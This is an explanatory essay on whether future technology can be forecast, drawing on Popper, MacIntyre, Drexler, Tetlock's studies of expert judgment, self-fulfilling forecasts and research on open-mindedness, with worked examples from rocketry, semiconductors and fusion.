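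Finally, Muehlhauser doubts how relevant Tetlock's results are to a foundation deciding whether to fund a new line of research. Tetlock picked questions with clear answers and usable base rates, and such a foundation often has neither. Its staff might do worse than Tetlock's experts because their questions are vaguer, or better because many of them have had training in calibration and know the results of Tetlock's earlier work. Muehlhauser rejects one popular lesson from that work, that expert forecasts become worthless after five years. When he looked up the original figures, he found that accuracy dropped less between short and longer horizons than he had assumed.

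Open Philanthropy decided to keep attaching probabilities to its long-range forecasts so that it could eventually score them. This avoids some faults of the older exercises, but many of the forecasts are still too imprecise to judge. The first useful results also take at least ten years to arrive.

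## Whether future technology can be known in principle

Old forecasts show how often people have been right about technology, but not how accurate they could be with better data and methods. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that part of the future is impossible to predict because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the view that one can predict the course of human history by discovering the laws, patterns or trends behind it. He called this view historicism and counted Plato, Hegel and Marx among its supporters. In the preface, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he wrote that he had earlier shown only that historicism was a poor method, and had since found a refutation. It has five steps:

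1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

Popper's opening premise, that knowledge influences history, is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, whose huge effects nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. He also points out that the premise doesn't specify which kind of knowledge is involved. McDonough thinks Popper's argument works against theories that claim to be scientific, such as Marx's, but not against Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive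 feeling for the destiny of cultures. This exception is of little use to technology forecasters, because other people can't check such a feeling and so have no reason to rely on it.

Popper thought it nearly self-evident that future knowledge is unpredictable. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. For example, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this argument was not a logical proof, but he said he had one. He published it in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he tried to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

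Self-prediction can fail even when nothing happens by chance. Suppose a computer has to announce at noon whether it will print "yes" or "no" at one o'clock, and its program makes it print the opposite of whatever it announced. The announcement will always be wrong. A second computer could predict the printout perfectly, as long as the first never received the prediction. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and forecasters are part of the society whose knowledge they try to predict.

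Reviewing *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, the biologist John Maynard Smith found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But forecasters rarely need certainty. A chess champion can be 99% sure that she will beat a beginner tomorrow, even though she can't predict her moves because she hasn't worked them out yet.

### Predicting a discovery without its content

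Some of Popper's admirers have claimed more for the argument than he did. Routledge, which publishes the book, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan's remark that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He thought economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions. Naimisha Forest compares this with the work of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. Turchin distinguishes scientific predictions, which people make to test a theory, from prophecies, which state unconditionally what will happen. Most long-range technology forecasts are prophecies in Turchin's sense.

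Defenders of Marx sometimes say that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Mises Wire notes that if this is true, Popper was wrong to call Marxism a form of historicism. But this defense does not answer Popper's criticism of historicism itself.

In 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach argued that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Popper reasoned that history is unpredictable because the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. That inference is open to doubt, since an outcome can be predictable even when some of the things that influence it are not. For example, anyone can predict a rush hour, even though the traffic is determined by when each of a million commuters leaves home, which nobody can predict.

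McDonough defends the step with the case of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control, but to avoid his mistake he only had to allow that farmers would somehow raise yields faster than he assumed. Someone who said so in 1798 would have been right without knowing about synthetic fertiliser, though it is less clear that they would have had good grounds.

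People sometimes have good grounds for predicting that a problem will be solved, even when they can't describe the solution. In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years. Its scientists could not know the sequence in advance, but they had essentially finished by 2003. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but there are still no fusion power stations. Popper's argument doesn't rule out either prediction, because neither specified what would be discovered. The genome scientists had better grounds because they could already read short stretches of DNA and mainly had to make the work faster and cheaper, whereas Bhabha was counting on physicists to invent a way to confine extremely hot gas.

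The history of simultaneous invention also suggests that some solutions don't depend on one person's unpredictable idea. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the subject, at least three other people had made working telephones years before Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But this pattern is easier to notice afterwards than to use in a forecast, because nobody keeps a list of the problems that many able people tried and failed to solve.

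Forecasters can also predict falling costs, such as the price of solar panels, without knowing which improvements will cause them. Popper had a reply to this kind of forecast too. He distinguished laws, which always hold, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. If a cost trend depends on a steady supply of discoveries, it will end when they stop coming, and no one can work out from the trend alone when that will be. This is no reason to prefer expert judgement, because formulas that extrapolate past costs did better in the comparison by Meng and colleagues.

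### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre made a related argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that his prediction can't come true, because he has just invented the wheel himself. MacIntyre concluded that "the notion of the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent" (quoted in the Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress*).

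Even asking the right question can require a concept that nobody has yet. *What Science Cannot Know*, published in First Things, gives the example of the ancient Romans, who had never thought of electronic computers and so could not predict their effect on society. New questions in science often arise from the answers to earlier ones, so today's scientists can't list all the questions their successors will study.

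MacIntyre's argument covers only inventions that consist mainly of a radically new concept. The Acton Institute applied it to some of Bill Gates's forecasts and conceded that much of what he described was not radically new. A Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, because he could name that purpose without describing, and so inventing, the device.

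People conceived of many machines long before anyone could build them. The Roots of Progress' *why did it take so long* mentions Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. People who knew of those designs could predict that someone would build such machines one day, and MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out such predictions.

The argument does explain why lists of future inventions leave things out. Every entry in Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations was an idea someone already had in 1967. Some entries failed for other reasons, such as cost or lack of demand. A list like theirs could be entirely accurate and still omit the most important invention of the period, and counting its hits and misses would not reveal the omission.

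MacIntyre gave three more reasons why human affairs are hard to predict. First, people cannot predict their own actions when these depend on decisions they have not yet made. An outside observer might predict them, but the observer also has decisions to make, and these may affect the people being observed. Second, social life resembles a game in which players gain by hiding their intentions. A company about to enter a market, for example, has good reason to mislead its rivals and anyone forecasting the industry. Third, pure chance affects events. In 1914 the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to the man who then shot him.

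Popper's explanation of why small accidents matter so much holds even if every event has a cause. Forecasters never measure the present exactly, and Maynard Smith agreed with Popper that a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an enormous difference later. Suppose that the error in a forecast begins at $\delta_0$ and doubles every $D$ days:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, 2^{t/D}$$

If errors double in a time $D$ of two days, measuring the present ten times more accurately keeps the forecast usable for only about 6.6 more days, because $2^{3.3}$ is about 10. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. The details of such a system soon become unpredictable, but some of its averages may remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day thirty years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

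MacIntyre accepted that much of social life is predictable. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a commentary for students, lists the kinds of predictability he meant: people keep to schedules, populations show statistical regularities, and nature and social conditions constrain what people can do. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* adds that he thought people need some predictability to plan their lives, and also need the freedom to defy expectations. He objected instead to social scientists and managers who claim authority on the grounds that they know laws of human behaviour.

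Of his four reasons, only the one about new concepts is a matter of logic. The others are obstacles that vary in size from case to case. Secrecy, for instance, makes it hard to forecast a new weapon but matters much less in forecasting how many people will be 60 in 2050. Records of past forecasts are therefore more useful than philosophical argument for judging how serious these obstacles are.

### Projecting engineering from known physics

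In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler agreed with Popper that predicting the content of new science makes no sense, because nobody can know facts that people have yet to learn. But he thought engineering was different, because engineers try to make something that works rather than find out what is true, and they can often design it using science they already have.

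Drexler called this kind of study exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as exploring the timeless implications of known physical law, as opposed to the time-bound consequences of human actions. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the principles of space travel before anyone could build a suitable rocket. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers early in the twentieth century lacked the skills and metalworking techniques to make large aerospace vehicles, but they understood how rockets work and could estimate the weight and strength of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

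Tsiolkovsky's formula, which he published in 1903, shows why they could be so sure:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed that a rocket gains, $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its masses at ignition and after it has burnt its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, which is typical of chemical fuels, must weigh 23 times as much at the start as at the end. Everything except fuel can make up only 4.4% of the starting mass. If the tanks and engines alone take up 8%, the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo.

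A rocket with two stages can reach orbit. Each stage has to supply only 4.7 kilometres per second, and 21% of the mass at ignition remains when its fuel is gone. Dropping the empty tanks and engines leaves about 13%. Since 13% of 13% is about 1.7%, a 100-tonne rocket can put roughly 1.7 tonnes into orbit. These calculations require no new science, and later discoveries in physics were very unlikely to overturn them.

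Drexler set out rules for such work in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machines. As Nanotechnology Now describes them, engineers should reject any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs materials stronger than known ones or those described by accepted physical models. He claimed only to find lower bounds on what technology could do. Engineers may discover better methods than the ones he analysed, but a sound design would still work.

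This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Popper ruled out all knowledge of future technology, but it only works if the designs are complete enough to test. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a critical assessment of Drexler's proposals, agrees that they do not obviously break physical laws. It objects that many vital components remain "black boxes", meaning Drexler said what they should do without fully working out how. A design like that may fail when someone tries to fill in the missing parts. Tsiolkovsky's rockets also lacked detailed designs for some parts, such as pumps and guidance, so the objection doesn't show Drexler was wrong, but it does make his case weaker than the case for rockets was.

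Even with a complete design, forecasters have little basis for predicting when anybody will build it. Fifty-four years passed between Tsiolkovsky's formula and the first satellite, and the date depended heavily on how much the United States and the Soviet Union spent on missiles. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an MIT Technology Review article in favour of molecular manufacturing, acknowledges a similar delay in computing. People knew the idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and that of a mechanical computer that follows a stored program a few years later, but engineers did not build computers from relays until about a century after that. The article put the products of molecular manufacturing a few decades away. Soft Machines quotes an advocacy group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which thought in the 2000s that someone might build a molecular fabricator within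 a decade. Nobody did, and the physics had given no reason to expect one in ten years rather than fifty.

People also sometimes invent things much later than they could have. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these "ideas behind their time", and The Roots of Progress collects examples, including the wheel. A list of everything that known physics allows would therefore include machines that someone will build next year and others that nobody will ever want.

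Forecasters also can't tell how people will use a machine just from knowing that it is feasible. Engineers in the 1960s were right that an airliner could fly faster than sound, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But it was expensive to run and so loud that many countries would not let it fly at supersonic speed over land, and supersonic travel never became normal. Drexler's distinction therefore supports claims that a technology is possible, but to say when it will arrive or what it will change, a forecaster has to predict human actions, which Drexler deliberately set aside.

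### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast adds to what people know, and they may act on it. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. According to McDonough, Marx helped to defeat his own prediction of revolution in the advanced capitalist countries, because capitalists could read his books, learn the weaknesses of their system and correct them. McDonough overstates the case when he says publication made the prediction fail. Governments and employers had other reasons to improve workers' conditions, including strikes and the spread of the vote, so it is hard to know how much Marx's books mattered.

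The same difficulty arises with the millennium bug. In the 1990s computer specialists warned that many programs stored years as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people credit the warnings with preventing a disaster. Others point out that countries that spent much less also had few problems, and conclude that the specialists exaggerated the danger.

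A published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, using the example of a market price. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon published a similar result about election forecasts in the same year. He considered both a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the predicted winner, and an underdog effect, in which they move away. In either case, a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it in advance.

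Suppose that an agency publishes a probability $f$ that the world will run short of lithium for batteries in five years. A higher figure leads companies to open more mines, which makes a shortage less likely. Let the true probability after publication be

$$g(f) = 0.8 - 0.6f$$

If the agency publishes a forecast of 0, nobody reacts and the probability is 0.8. If it publishes 0.8, the probability drops to 0.32, so the forecast is much too high. An accurate forecast has to equal the probability that results from publishing it, which means that $g(f) = f$. Solving $0.8 - 0.6f = f$ gives $f = 0.5$ as the only accurate forecast. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

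At least one fixed point exists whenever $g$ is continuous and gives a probability between 0 and 1, inclusive, for every $f$ in that range. The difference $g(f) - f$ can't be negative when $f$ is 0 and can't be positive when $f$ is 1. Because $g$ is continuous, the difference has no jumps, so it must be zero for some $f$, which is then a fixed point. The proofs in both 1954 papers rely on a more general theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

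If the probability of an event doesn't change continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that remains correct once published. Suppose an agency publishes the probability of a lithium shortage, and the government will build its own mines only if that figure is 50% or more. The probability of a shortage is 20% with the mines and 90% without them. Publishing a figure below 50% makes the actual probability 90%, and publishing 50% or more makes it 20%, so every possible forecast is wrong. Jumps like this are likely when one large organisation acts on a fixed threshold. They matter less when thousands of companies react at different levels, because their combined response is smoother.

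There can also be several consistent forecasts. Suppose that confidence in a new technology attracts investment, which makes success more likely, and that $g(f) = 3f^2 - 2f^3$, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The technology fails if everyone expects failure, because nobody invests, and succeeds if everyone expects success. Either forecast would turn out to be right if everyone believed it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0 or 1, and choosing a forecast amounts to choosing an outcome. A forecast of 0.5 is also consistent, but a small departure from it tends to grow. Publishing 0.6 produces a probability of about 0.65, and publishing that produces about 0.72.

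Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct forecast in private. They showed that a published forecast can still be accurate, but their result doesn't help anyone make the private one. The forecaster also has to know the reaction function $g$. A pollster can learn something about how voters react from earlier elections, but nobody has comparable records of how companies and governments respond to technology forecasts over thirty years. Those responses will also depend partly on what people have learnt by then, so finding $g$ for a long-range forecast runs into Popper's problem of predicting future knowledge.

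A consistent forecast may not be the most useful either. In the lithium example, if the agency says 50%, it is accurate, but the risk stays at 50%. If it says 100%, the risk falls to 20%, but the agency has exaggerated and will usually look foolish. People would probably trust its next warning less, which would change $g$. A better approach is to publish conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a shortage if companies open no new mines and the probability if they open ten. Popper's argument allows conditional predictions, and companies can act on them without making them false.

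### The semiconductor roadmap

For more than twenty years, the computer chip industry published forecasts that it also used as plans. In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, began to publish a roadmap of the technical improvements needed over the next fifteen years. The roadmap gave target dates for improvements such as reducing the size of the smallest structures on a chip. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade, and the last international edition came out in 2016.

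Chipmakers depend on suppliers of lenses, chemicals and manufacturing equipment, who need years to develop each new generation. Suppliers who are ready much too early have no customers, and chipmakers can't produce anything until their suppliers are ready. The roadmap gave all of them the same dates, and each had more reason to invest because it expected the others to invest too. This is the situation with several consistent forecasts, in which confidence helps to produce success.

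Some of the roadmap's entries were for things that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, and later editions marked these in red. The engineers could name a problem and the date by which somebody had to solve it without predicting the content of a discovery, the kind of prediction Popper had ruled out. Researchers could then concentrate on the red entries.

The forecasts were not exactly right, partly because companies tried to beat them. The 1994 edition forecast chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001 and 130-nanometre features in 2004, but manufacturers reached these sizes in 1999 and 2001. The roadmap's contribution to this progress is also uncertain, since chips had been improving at a fairly steady rate for decades before the first edition. Without the roadmap, suppliers might have coordinated less well, but they would still have had strong commercial reasons to keep improving their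 products.

Shared expectations could not overcome every physical obstacle. The 2001 edition predicted that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most on sale that year ran at 2 to 4 gigahertz. Chips that switched much faster would have produced more heat than ordinary computers could remove. Manufacturers kept shrinking the features on chips and used the extra space to put several processors on each one.

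## Closed-mindedness and how it differs from confidence

The engineers who in 2001 forecast 10-gigahertz processors were badly wrong, but they lowered the figure in later editions of their roadmap. Other forecasters keep the same view for decades whatever happens. Both kinds may sound equally sure at the start, so stated confidence is a poor guide to how a forecaster will treat opposing evidence and ideas.

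### Definitions

The philosopher Heather Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Dogmatism is narrower: being unwilling to engage seriously with alternatives to a belief one already holds. In Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017), she gives the example of Donald, who grew up believing that poor Americans are lazy. When he sees an article that blames poverty on a lack of opportunity, he thinks it silly and scrolls past without considering whether it might be right.

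Battaly argues that people can be closed-minded in ways that Donald is not. Someone with no opinion on a subject can form one while ignoring relevant evidence, like an analyst who bases her first forecast of battery prices only on manufacturers' brochures. People can also close their minds to sources, questions and methods. An engineer who has compared every rival battery but refuses to look at an economist's cost curves is closed-minded about a method.

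She also includes people who are willing to consider alternatives but unable to notice them, for example because of indoctrination. They may not deserve blame, but for anyone relying on a forecast, it makes little difference whether the forecaster refused to look at an alternative or could not see it.

Philosophers define open-mindedness in several ways. Philosophy News' *What is Open-mindedness* quotes Jason Baehr's definition, in which an open-minded person is willing and, within limits, able to step outside their usual standpoint and take another one seriously. Baehr adds that when this involves assessing the other view, the person must be ready to adjust their beliefs to the result. Without that condition, a forecaster who read and answered every critic but was never ready to change a forecast could still count as open-minded.

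Wayne Riggs thinks open-mindedness is mainly an attitude towards oneself, an awareness that any of one's beliefs could be wrong. This explains how someone can be open-minded and still hold firm beliefs, since they can be sure of something while remembering that they have been sure before and wrong. Admitting fallibility in general is easy, but it is useful in forecasting only if it leads people to look for their mistakes.

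### Two forecasters and one piece of news

Suppose a ministry asks Clara and David whether any fusion power station will be selling electricity by 2045. Clara says there is a 95% chance that none will, and David says 60%. Then an experimental plant produces more electricity than it uses for a whole month. Both had agreed beforehand that such a result would be ten times as likely if commercial fusion was coming by 2045 as it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule tells them how far to move:

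$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{news if no station is coming})}{P(\text{news if one is coming})}$$

Here the fraction is one tenth. Clara's odds against fusion were 19 to 1, so they fall to 1.9 to 1, and she lowers her forecast from 95% to 66%. David's odds were 1.5 to 1 and should fall to 0.15 to 1, or 13%. But he dismisses the result as a publicity stunt without reading about it, and stays at 60%. Their forecasts are now close, although only Clara has considered the news. David seemed more open at first because his probability was closer to 50%.

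Clara may still be overconfident. If events she gives a 95% chance happen only 75% of the time, she is poorly calibrated, perhaps because she learnt the wrong base rate or misjudged the strength of her evidence. An overconfident but open-minded forecaster can correct this after a run of bad scores, while a closed-minded one may find reasons to ignore the scores too.

Firm confidence can also be well founded. A physicist who gives a perpetual-motion machine practically no chance of working, and doesn't read the inventor's latest plans, has an enormous number of experiments to support her view. She could also say what would change her mind, such as several independent laboratories running the machine for a year in a sealed room. Asking forecasters to name such evidence in advance is a reasonable test of openness, though a closed-minded forecaster can pass it by naming evidence that nobody could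 ever observe.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence on thinking style and accuracy comes from Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists anonymously made about 28,000 predictions. The questions usually had three possible outcomes, according to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the number of predictions as 82,361, probably because it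 counts each outcome separately.

On average the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins adds that they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. (In Tetlock's later study of 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation did have an advantage.)

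An expert can know something about the future and still lose to the chimpanzee. A forecaster who gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance gets a Brier score of 0.22 whatever happens (lower is better). A forecaster who always gives one outcome 100% scores 0 when right and 0.67 when wrong, and so must be right two-thirds of the time to average 0.22. An expert who forecasts with the same certainty and is right 60% of the time averages 0.27 and loses, although random picks would be right only a third of the time. Overstating what they knew could therefore explain much of the experts' poor showing.

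The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. The Brier score penalizes such errors only lightly. If 15% of a group of events happen, a forecaster who says 0% for all of them scores 0.15, and one who says 15% scores 0.13. But someone who relied on the 0% forecast would not have prepared for events that happened about one time in seven.

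Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secrets. Tetlock took his names for the two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had used a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects, set aside complications, and were more likely to call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined several approaches and changed direction more often as they explained a forecast. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than the simple rules. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all of these.

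Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. They estimated beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he used Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence in their view they should have lost. Collins reports that foxes surprised by a result moved about 59% of the amount the rule required, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the rule required a drop from 80% to 50%, the average fox would have dropped to about 62% and the average hedgehog to about 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

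These figures come closer to measuring closed-mindedness than the accuracy scores do, because they compare people with standards they had set themselves. Foxes also resisted bad news, but less than hedgehogs did. Tetlock did not assign thinking styles at random, so hedgehogs might have done worse partly because of another factor associated with their style.

Tetlock also found in the book that the hedgehogs with the most extreme views did worst of all on longer-range questions in their own specialities, where one might expect knowledge to help most. Foxes could be too open. When Tetlock had experts imagine detailed scenarios for a country's future, foxes in particular raised the probability of each one until the total exceeded 100%. Even an alternative that a forecaster has considered seriously may deserve a probability of only 1%.

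Tetlock has objected to the use of his results to dismiss experts. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he told 80,000 Hours that it was a dangerous misreading of his book to say it justified ignoring expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit. Refusing to listen to experts at all is also closed-minded.

### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock became interested in expert judgement in the 1980s, when he saw how American political advisers explained the changes in the Soviet Union. As he recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals had feared that Ronald Reagan's policies would push the Soviets back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the system would never change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Yet nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way, and conservatives said American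 pressure had forced the Soviets to change. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) used the phrase "outcome-irrelevant learning" for situations like this, where people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes his later, systematic study of such explanations. He followed experts as events seemed to confirm or refute their forecasts, and examined how well their defences protected their confidence. One of the most popular defences was that the prediction had almost come true. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and say it would have succeeded with better organisers. Others said they were wrong only about the timing. Some blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen, or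 argued that they had made the right mistake, because underestimating the Soviet threat would have been worse than overestimating it.

Any of these defences can be true. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by about one percentage point, so anyone who had predicted that Canada would break up came close to being right. But people reveal their bias by using the defences unevenly. The experts who had predicted that Canada would stay together had just as much reason to say they had almost been wrong, but Tetlock found that people seldom examine their successes that way. The defences are also most useful to forecasters who claimed near-certainty, since someone who had said 50% would have had nothing to explain.

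The timing defence is especially tempting in long-range technology forecasting, because a machine that has not arrived may still arrive later. A forecaster who uses it ought to give a new date, lower their confidence and say which assumption failed. The economist Paul Samuelson did only the first of these in his forecasts of Soviet growth. In the 1961 edition of his widely used textbook, he showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one as early as 1984 and perhaps by 1997. Later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, which by 1980 were 2002 to 2012. The earliest date was 23 years away in 1961 and 22 years away in 1980. He did not discuss why the earlier forecasts had failed, beyond remarks about bad weather in the Soviet Union. As late as 1989 he wrote that the Soviet economy proved that a socialist command economy could "function and even thrive".

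Many Western economists overestimated Soviet growth, and the official statistics were unreliable, so the 1961 forecast may have been a reasonable mistake. The later editions are harder to defend because Samuelson only moved the dates, even though the gap had failed to close as expected for nineteen years, which was evidence against the assumed growth rates.

### Open-minded thinking and accuracy

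Psychologists use the term actively open-minded thinking for the habit of looking for evidence against one's favoured view and weighing it fairly. They usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. In 2013 Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers published three studies in which people estimated or predicted uncertain quantities and could often choose how much information to collect first. The researchers also measured determination, enjoyment of thinking, and the tendency to hold out for the best option. Only actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy, apparently because it led people to collect more information.

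A larger test came from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. Mellers and Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In 2015 they and their colleagues reported on 743 of its participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.1 with scores for open-minded thinking, compared with about 0.2 for scores on a test of abstract reasoning and about 0.5 for how often people updated their forecasts.

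One can turn a correlation $r$ into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score on the questionnaire or test is also the more accurate forecaster. If both measures follow a normal distribution, that chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is about 53% for open-minded thinking, barely better than chance, and about 67% for frequent updating. How often people updated their forecasts therefore predicted their accuracy much better than their beliefs about good thinking did. But part of the advantage of updating is mechanical, because someone who returns to a question every week uses newer information than someone who answered it once.

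The questionnaire's weak result may also reflect who took part. People who volunteer to have strangers score their predictions for two years are probably more open-minded than average, and correlations tend to shrink when people in a group are alike. Slate Star Codex's review of *Superforecasting* describes the project's best forecasters as people who argue with themselves, challenge their first impressions and correct their errors. But Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the team's success to training, teamwork, identifying talent, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining forecasts. Open-mindedness could help with several of these, but it was only part of the explanation. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the tournaments provide no direct evidence about forecasts for 2050.

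Feeling like an expert may make people less open-minded. In 2015, Victor Ottati and colleagues reported six experiments supporting what they called the earned dogmatism effect, the idea that people think experts are entitled to be dogmatic. In one experiment, participants given an easy political quiz did well and then described themselves as less open to other political opinions than those given a hard quiz. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated several of the experiments and reported in 2018 that the effect appeared with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. The participants were also not experts, and they reported their attitudes rather than evaluating real evidence. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that decades of research make a person closed-minded.

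### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistaken denials by experts and sorted them into two kinds. One kind, failure of nerve, happens when people have all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. Critics who called space travel impossible in the 1950s are an example, since Tsiolkovsky had published the rocket equation half a century earlier.

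A failure of imagination happens when people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He was right that no one could fetch a sample. But about 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, and astronomers began to identify elements in stars from their light.

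Failures of nerve fit Battaly's definition well, because the expert rejects an available alternative without working through it. Failures of imagination are less clearly closed-minded. Nobody could have expected Comte to think of spectroscopy. His mistake was to say "never", which meant ruling out every method anyone might invent.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

People arguing about expert forecasts often cite three stories of this sort, which are less clear-cut than they sound. The philosopher Toby Ord tells them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the same cases in a 2017 essay. Both wanted to show that experts' confident denials, including denials that advanced AI could come soon, offer little reassurance.

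In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". A report of the speech annoyed Leo Szilard and prompted his idea for the nuclear chain reaction, which according to the usual story came to him the next day. Toby Ord notes that the idea may have come somewhat later, and that Rutherford may have been hiding his real view because he worried about where such research could lead. If Rutherford was hiding his view, the speech is weak evidence of how well he could forecast, but it is still a warning against relying on what experts say in public.

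Enrico Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said 10%. Fermi's team produced a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The case shows how much wording can mislead, since many listeners would take a remote possibility to mean far less than 10%. It can't show that Fermi was badly calibrated, because it is a single case. But a listener who made no preparations would have been equally unready whether his estimate was bad or just badly expressed.

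In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The speech is the only source for the remark, and Wilbur may have remembered it accurately or improved it for the audience. He may also have said it in frustration after a disappointing season of glider tests. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, and not as a considered public forecast.

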